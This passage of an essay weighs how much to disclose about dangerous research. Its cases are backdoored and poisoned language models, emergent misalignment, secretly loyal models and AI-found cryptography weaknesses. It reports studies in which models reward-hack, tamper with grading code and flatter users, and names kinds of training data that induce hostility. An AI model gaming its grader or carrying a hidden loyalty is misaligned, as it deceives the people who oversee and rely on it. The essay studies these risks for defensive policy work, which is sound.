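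One objection to publishing is that researchers can give this evidence to companies and governments privately. The UK AI Security Institute helped produce the poisoning study, so the British government did not have to wait for the paper, and neither did Anthropic. But other governments and smaller developers, which also train or buy models, did have to wait. Private evidence also can't create the broad scientific agreement that Hubinger and colleagues hoped for, because outside experts can't challenge it.

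The same applies to chips, though the evidence needed is simpler. Kaspersky's notice on the Qualcomm flaw contained most of what a government office would need to decide whether to replace its phones.

Published evidence can also mislead when people repeat the most striking number without its conditions. For example, "250 documents can poison a model" sounds as if it applies to any hidden behaviour in any model. Anthropic said in its summary that it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and the later experiments suggest that harmful behaviour takes more documents.

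Different decisions call for different evidence. The gibberish result is good evidence for a regulator considering whether developers should keep records of their training data, because it shows that very small amounts of text can matter. The experiment by Hu and colleagues is more relevant to a company deciding which commands an AI agent may run on its computers. Both the regulator and the company can use the results without seeing the poisoned documents.

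## Announcing a finding while withholding the method

Souly and colleagues published how well their gibberish backdoor worked but withheld the code and the poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues released the code for a more harmful backdoor.

*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, 2023) reviews how biology, computer security and nuclear research handle dangerous information, and advises AI companies not to treat publication as all or nothing. A company can share a model's weights, let people query the model without the weights, report what the model can do, or explain how it was trained. It can also choose who gets each of these, and when.

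### Five levels of disclosure

A team that has made a misaligned model could make five things public.

| What the team makes public | What a defender can do with it | What an attacker can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The fact that the result exists | Look for the danger, ask suppliers about it, switch to an alternative if there is one | Decide that a search is worth the effort |
| Measurements | Judge how serious the danger is and which tests miss it | Choose the version that is hardest to detect |
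| The trained model | Try out detectors and repairs | Trick someone into using it |
| The training data | Teach a filter what to look for | Train other models on it |
| The full method | Make many kinds of test case, including with new models | Make harmful models, including with new and stronger ones |

Chip flaws can be disclosed at similar levels of detail. Kaspersky named the affected Qualcomm chips and the general type of error but released no exploit, while Paradigm Shift released a full account of usbliter8 with working code.

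Releasing one level often reveals part of another. For example, publishing the training data reveals most of the method even if the team withholds its settings, because fine-tuning is a standard technique and anyone who has the examples can learn the rest from ordinary documentation.

A trained model can reveal some of its training data. Microsoft's scanner works partly because poisoned models tend to reproduce fragments of the data used to poison them, and an attacker who downloads such a model can collect the same fragments. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* also cites experiments in which models acquired traits from training data even after filtering. If a released model's output is used to train other models, its trait might spread to them without anyone learning how the first team produced it.

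Sometimes announcing a finding gives away the method. Research on emergent misalignment made the surprising finding that training on examples of insecure code could make a model hostile in general, so anyone who reads a one-sentence summary learns what kind of examples to use. The news that some backdoors survive safety training reveals much less about how to plant a durable one. A team therefore has to check what its own announcement would reveal, and can't assume that announcing a finding without the method is always safe.

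### Withholding the model or withholding the method

When Hubinger and colleagues argued for building model organisms in 2023, they assumed that researchers would publish their methods and keep the models private. One of the researchers behind the 2026 secret-loyalties agenda has suggested nearly the opposite. When a reader commented that the work seemed "very dual use", meaning that it could help attackers as well as defenders, the researcher agreed and replied that it would be good to make secretly loyal models and record what studying them showed, but bad to explain how to make them. This was a personal view, but the agenda itself recommends releasing model organisms as shared infrastructure, with standards for responsible disclosure. Following both suggestions would mean sharing the models while withholding the method.

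Releasing a misaligned model while withholding the method used to make it limits what an attacker gets. The model's abilities are fixed, and the team can build it on a small model that could do little damage. If the method were published, readers could apply it to any model they can train, which may be much stronger by next year.

But the agenda also calls for reproducible models and for research into which ways of planting a loyalty are practical. Nobody can reproduce a model without knowing how it was trained. Researchers who build such a model could share those details privately with other defenders, but someone would have to decide who counts as a defender.

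Withholding the method also makes test results harder to interpret. When MacDiarmid and colleagues detected sleeper agents almost perfectly, they suspected that their success was partly due to how the backdoor had been put into the model. They had reason to suspect this because they knew how their own team had done it. Someone who receives only a finished model can't easily tell whether a detector is responding to the hidden loyalty or to a side effect of unusual training. If it is responding to a side effect, it might miss a loyalty that an attacker had planted differently.

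There is also a risk that someone uploads a released model under another name and people use it without knowing what it is.

Researchers have not settled on either policy. Hughes and colleagues released their backdoored models. The papers on sleeper agents and on the 2025 auditing game described how the teams trained their models, and researchers have since reconstructed both. If a paper explains how to make a model, keeping the original private evidently delays others for only a limited time, as OpenAI found with GPT-2.

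A team could also keep the model on its own computers and let approved outsiders run tests there. The outsiders could try tools that examine the model's internals, which they could not do through an ordinary chat service, and they would not have a copy to pass on. The team would have to spend time and money hosting them, and it would control who may check its work.

### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

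Companies that withhold a method still have to decide how much to say about it. Anthropic and OpenAI faced this decision in 2026 over a different kind of danger, and they chose a bare announcement.

Much of the encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that seem to require too much computation for an attacker to solve. If someone finds a way to solve one of them with far less, correcting the code doesn't help, because the code already does what its designers intended.

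On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had independently discovered that some of the cryptography used on the internet is weaker than people had thought. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so they are as old as the algorithms, but the companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. The companies had reported the findings to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods, the names of the affected algorithms and the exact dates of the discoveries.

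The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects sensitive American communications and spies on foreign ones, had already urged the owners of the most sensitive networks on 2 December to replace their encryption faster. In a separate statement, the NSA and two other US bodies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but that there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026).

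Outsiders have partly checked these claims once. The NSA briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (a different body from the Dutch one), whose chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

The companies had sometimes disclosed more. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and a better attack on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. In November, Anthropic also published work on the mathematics behind newer encryption standards, which outside cryptographers soon judged to be no threat to cryptography in use. The company seems to publish in full unless a working system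 is at risk.

### Why a replacement changes the decision

A bare announcement could be useful here because the replacement already exists. The US standards body NIST has approved post-quantum algorithms, which cryptographers designed to resist future quantum computers. They rely on different mathematics, and the two companies say the new algorithms don't have the newly found weaknesses. An organisation can switch to them without knowing which older algorithm is weak or how the attack works. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later.

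There is no such replacement for a model's capacity to learn from bad examples. If a company hears only that someone has found a new way to misalign models, it can tighten its checks, but it can't switch to a kind of fine-tuning where the method is known to fail. A warning about a misalignment method usually has to include some measurements before anyone can act on it.

Even in cryptography, some devices can't receive the replacement. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, advises equipment buyers to ask how they could change the algorithm a device uses to check its firmware. Some makers may have to admit that the only way is to replace the circuit board. A boot ROM that checked signatures with a broken algorithm would accept a forged bootloader, and no update could correct it, so the algorithm's weakness would be as permanent as a flaw in the chip.

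Messages already sent can't be fixed either. The NSA warns that adversaries are recording encrypted traffic now to decrypt later. This is a good reason to announce such a weakness early, even without details, because anyone who delays switching to new encryption keeps sending messages that adversaries can record and later decrypt. Under Britain's existing timetable, organisations with high-value data should finish the most important work by the start of 2031. One that finished in mid-2027 would stop sending messages with the old protection three and a half years sooner.

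Replacing old algorithms quickly has its own risk, because cryptographers have had less time to examine the new ones. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was surprised by the NSA's call because the new algorithms are relatively young. An AI model helped to weaken HAWK, which was also meant to resist quantum computers.

### What readers worked out from the advice

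The official warnings did not name the weak algorithms, but the accompanying advice contained possible clues. Most public-key encryption on the web uses either RSA, an older method, or elliptic curves, which come in several sizes. The NSA told network operators to list the algorithms they used and to look especially for any outside its approved lists. Its examples of unapproved algorithms included the smaller curves but not RSA.

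Within hours, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) wrote in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that the widely used 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had believed. He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a new quantum method would not be a serious threat without progress in building quantum computers, and the NSA had mentioned none.

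Hurst trusts Valsorda's judgment but read the same list with less confidence. The NSA's earlier guidance had already approved the larger curves and RSA with long keys, so he would have expected to see them in the new advice whether or not anyone had found an attack. Their disagreement comes down to a ratio:

odds after reading the list = odds before × *P*(list | small curves weak) / *P*(list | small curves sound)

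If the NSA would have written much the same list in either case, the ratio is close to one and the list provides almost no evidence.

Valsorda also cited as evidence the NSA's decision to accept a combination of old and new encryption that it had previously advised against, apparently because it was the quickest option to install. That shows the NSA was in a hurry, but Hurst has a simpler explanation, which is that AI is getting better at mathematics and the government knows how slowly its systems change. The government gave federal agencies until December 2009 to adopt a security measure for internet addresses, and nearly seventeen years later NIST still finds federal sites without it.

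*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects several later hints. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had been briefed, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Schneier reported hearing from a reliable source that a particular 256-bit curve was broken in the cryptographers' sense, which is broader than the everyday one.

An attacker who read all this would know where to start looking, though the hints may be wrong. The NSA could have protected the secret better by warning equally about every old algorithm. But an operator with thousands of systems needs to know which to fix first, and advice that tells them is likely to point to the weakness. A laboratory that tells developers to remove a particular kind of text from their training data is likely to hint at its method in the same way.

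### Goldwasser's distinction

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports restraint in disclosure but not in research. She argues that responsible disclosure is essential when a discovery could threaten systems in use, particularly when people need time to assess it and respond (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She welcomes closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers.

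Goldwasser objects to slowing the research itself. Cryptographers trust an algorithm because many people have tried to break it and failed, so fewer attempts would give everyone less reason to trust it. She also doesn't think a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in public confidence in cryptography, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

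Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in defence of continuing to test their models, but her argument gives less support to keeping the results secret for long. If others are likely to make the same discovery, secrecy only gains time, and the open review that she credits for the strength of modern cryptography can't start until somebody publishes. Delaying publication makes sense while people are installing a replacement, but for a misalignment method it makes sense only if somebody is using the time to build a defence.

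Her distinction is still useful for AI research. A laboratory can keep studying a training method it considers too dangerous to publish, and critics can oppose publication without opposing the experiments.

### What secrecy costs

The most obvious drawback of withholding a method is that outsiders can't check the claim. How serious this is depends on the type of result. Matthew Green's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out that a complete attack such as the one on HAWK is very easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys and signs messages. That attack took a few hours against a weakened version of the scheme. An attack that only somewhat reduces the computation needed to break a cipher is harder to check. A computer can verify a formal proof, but experts still have to confirm that the theorem expresses the intended claim.

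A finder can sometimes demonstrate a complete attack without revealing how it works. An outsider could create a new key and challenge the finder to forge a signature for that key. Success would show that the attack works and which algorithm it breaks, but not the method. Similarly, a team with a backdoored model could take new prompts from an outside auditor, add the trigger, and let the auditor watch the model misbehave. The auditor would learn that the backdoor exists, but not whether the method works on other models.

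That last limitation is itself a drawback. Other researchers can repeat the measurements on a released model, but they have to train their own models to find out whether the method generalises. Turner and colleagues could show that emergent misalignment affects models from three companies because Betley and colleagues had explained the original experiment. The dispute over how broad the effect is also depended on a reader knowing how Betley's team had chosen its questions, which the headline rate alone would not have shown.

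Secrecy also favours people who already have access to the information. Soghoian, who writes on privacy and national security, understands that the experts who know about the cryptographic weaknesses have promised to keep them secret. If they speak, they may lose access to information about the most important event in their field during their careers, so the experts best able to correct a false rumour are under the most pressure to stay silent. Academic cryptographers have said little about the findings, and NIST's one statement named no algorithms.

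The first insider was also a possible attacker, and Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses and had kept them secret to use them. He has no evidence that it did, and says that only people with access to classified information could know. But telling a government first protects the public only if that government puts defence ahead of spying. A chip maker that is told about a flaw in its own product doesn't usually have this conflict, because it has little reason to exploit the flaw.

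A company that withholds a misalignment method can use it to test its own models, while its rivals and customers have to take its word for the results. The method also stays with employees who have access to powerful models. Company insiders make up most of Banerjee's longer list of people who might benefit from a secretly loyal AI, so withholding the method doesn't keep it from every likely attacker.

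Announcing a finding without the method can also cause alarm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings in which even security experts struggled to judge the danger. Cryptocurrencies fell sharply and shares in security companies rose. By Saturday a US official was assuring people that nobody was draining their bank accounts and they didn't need to hoard food. Soghoian worries more about a rushed replacement of encryption, which could cost far more than a planned one and take important systems down.

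Some of that alarm came from rumours about other mathematical results, so secrecy doesn't explain all of it. But if the companies had been able to give a rough estimate of what an attack would cost, it might have helped ordinary businesses judge whether they were likely targets. The companies may have had good reason not to give one, since an attacker could use the same estimate to decide whether to try.

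### Published descriptions as training data

A paper on making AI models misaligned could make later models slightly worse even if no attacker reads it, because developers train models on text from the public web, and some of that text describes AI systems behaving badly. A paper about a hardware flaw doesn't change the chip it describes.

Researchers at Anthropic tested this idea in *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task properly. The team trained models of five sizes on one of two sets of invented documents. One set claimed that Anthropic's model Claude often hacks its rewards, and the other claimed that it doesn't. Both sets made only general statements and gave no examples of how to cheat.

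The team then tested whether the models misled users in writing tasks, flattered users' political views, or tampered with the code that graded their work. In the largest model, the documents about cheating roughly doubled the rate of reward hacking. The share of answers in which the largest models reasoned about how to please the grader rose from under 1 per cent to somewhere below 10 per cent. The documents that denied cheating made it less common than in an untreated model.

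The larger set of documents contained 150 million tokens (words and word fragments), and most of the change had appeared after 59 million. Assuming 20,000 tokens per paper, 59 million tokens is equivalent to about 3,000 long research papers making the same claim. A few researchers describing a new danger will not produce nearly that much text, although a striking result can attract thousands of articles and comments. The team also acknowledged that its set-up was close to a worst case.

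In this experiment, later training with Anthropic's usual methods for making models helpful, honest and harmless removed the entire increase in reward hacking, to within the margin of error. If that holds more widely, developers who know about a published danger can train against it, and their usual training might be enough.

Results from experiments in 2026 were more mixed. Graf and colleagues used comments favouring one company to give their largest model a preference for it, and later training removed most of that preference. Later training did not remove Hu and colleagues' backdoor. Published papers about AI are more like the comments than the backdoor, because they describe a general tendency and aren't designed to link it to a trigger. Ordinary publication therefore probably has a small effect, but these results don't show that it has none, and nobody seems to have measured the effect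 for a danger that wasn't already in the models' training text.

Anthropic's documents contained no method, so a team that publishes only a description of bad behaviour still runs this risk. Publishing training data is the most likely to cause trouble, particularly a large set of invented documents describing how an AI misbehaves. A team can share such documents with other researchers behind a login or in an encrypted file, where programs that collect web text are unlikely to pick them up. Moving all discussion of new dangers to private channels would be a much greater sacrifice, because independent researchers would lose access and could no longer point out mistakes.

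### Who should decide

All these choices require judgment, and competent people will sometimes judge wrongly. This matters more when several groups hold the same secret. Suppose ten teams have each discovered a dangerous method that nobody should publish, and each has a 10 per cent chance of mistakenly deciding to publish it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one team publishes is

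1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.65

If ten teams discover the method and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly publishing it, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will, and the others can't undo the disclosure. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. The risk rises with the number of teams, reaching 88 per cent with twenty. To bring the risk for ten teams down to 10 per cent, each would have to reduce its own chance of error to about 1 per cent.

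The curse can arise even when every team has good motives and none is racing to be first, because the team that publishes is likely to be the one that has most underestimated the danger. A team that is keener to publish than others with the same result therefore has some reason to doubt its own estimate.

If the same ten teams agreed to publish only when more than half voted for it, the chance of a mistaken publication would fall to about 1 in 7,000. That figure assumes their mistakes are independent. If all ten relied on the same misleading experiment, they would probably go wrong together, and a vote would add little. The teams would also have to know about one another, which is difficult when each is keeping its discovery secret.

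Giving every team a veto has the reverse problem. If publication would do good and each of ten teams had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly objecting, at least one would block it 65 per cent of the time. Wasil and colleagues give a good reason to prefer this mistake, which is that a team can publish later but can't take a publication back. But publishing later can't recover the messages that adversaries recorded in the meantime or protect people who have already been attacked.

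Wasil and colleagues recommend that AI companies set up review boards with members from their safety and security teams, and that researchers answer a set of questions about catastrophic risks before they publish or share a model. They also propose storing findings in private repositories that record the date, which could show who made a discovery first and would remove one motive for rushing to publish.

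A board of employees can catch a careless decision, but it still shares the company's interests. Publication attracts investors and talented staff, as Wasil and colleagues note, while secrecy can hide a weakness in the company's product. For a misalignment method, the board should therefore include outsiders, among them a researcher from another laboratory who could judge whether the method is new. It should also include someone who represents the people who rely on the models, since they have the strongest claim to hear about the danger but seldom take part in the decision.

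Governments need a similar check. The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to reveal security flaws it finds. Soghoian thinks the process is biased towards secrecy and doubts that it covers attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. He argues that a decision to keep such a weakness secret should involve people outside the intelligence agencies.

Whoever decides to withhold a method should also set a date for reviewing that decision. The main advantage of waiting is that the method can still be published later, but this helps little if nobody is responsible for checking whether it should be. A review could take place when a defence becomes available, when there is evidence that attackers have found the method, or after a year. Anthropic and OpenAI gave no date in their joint statement for publishing their methods or for reconsidering the decision to withhold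 them.
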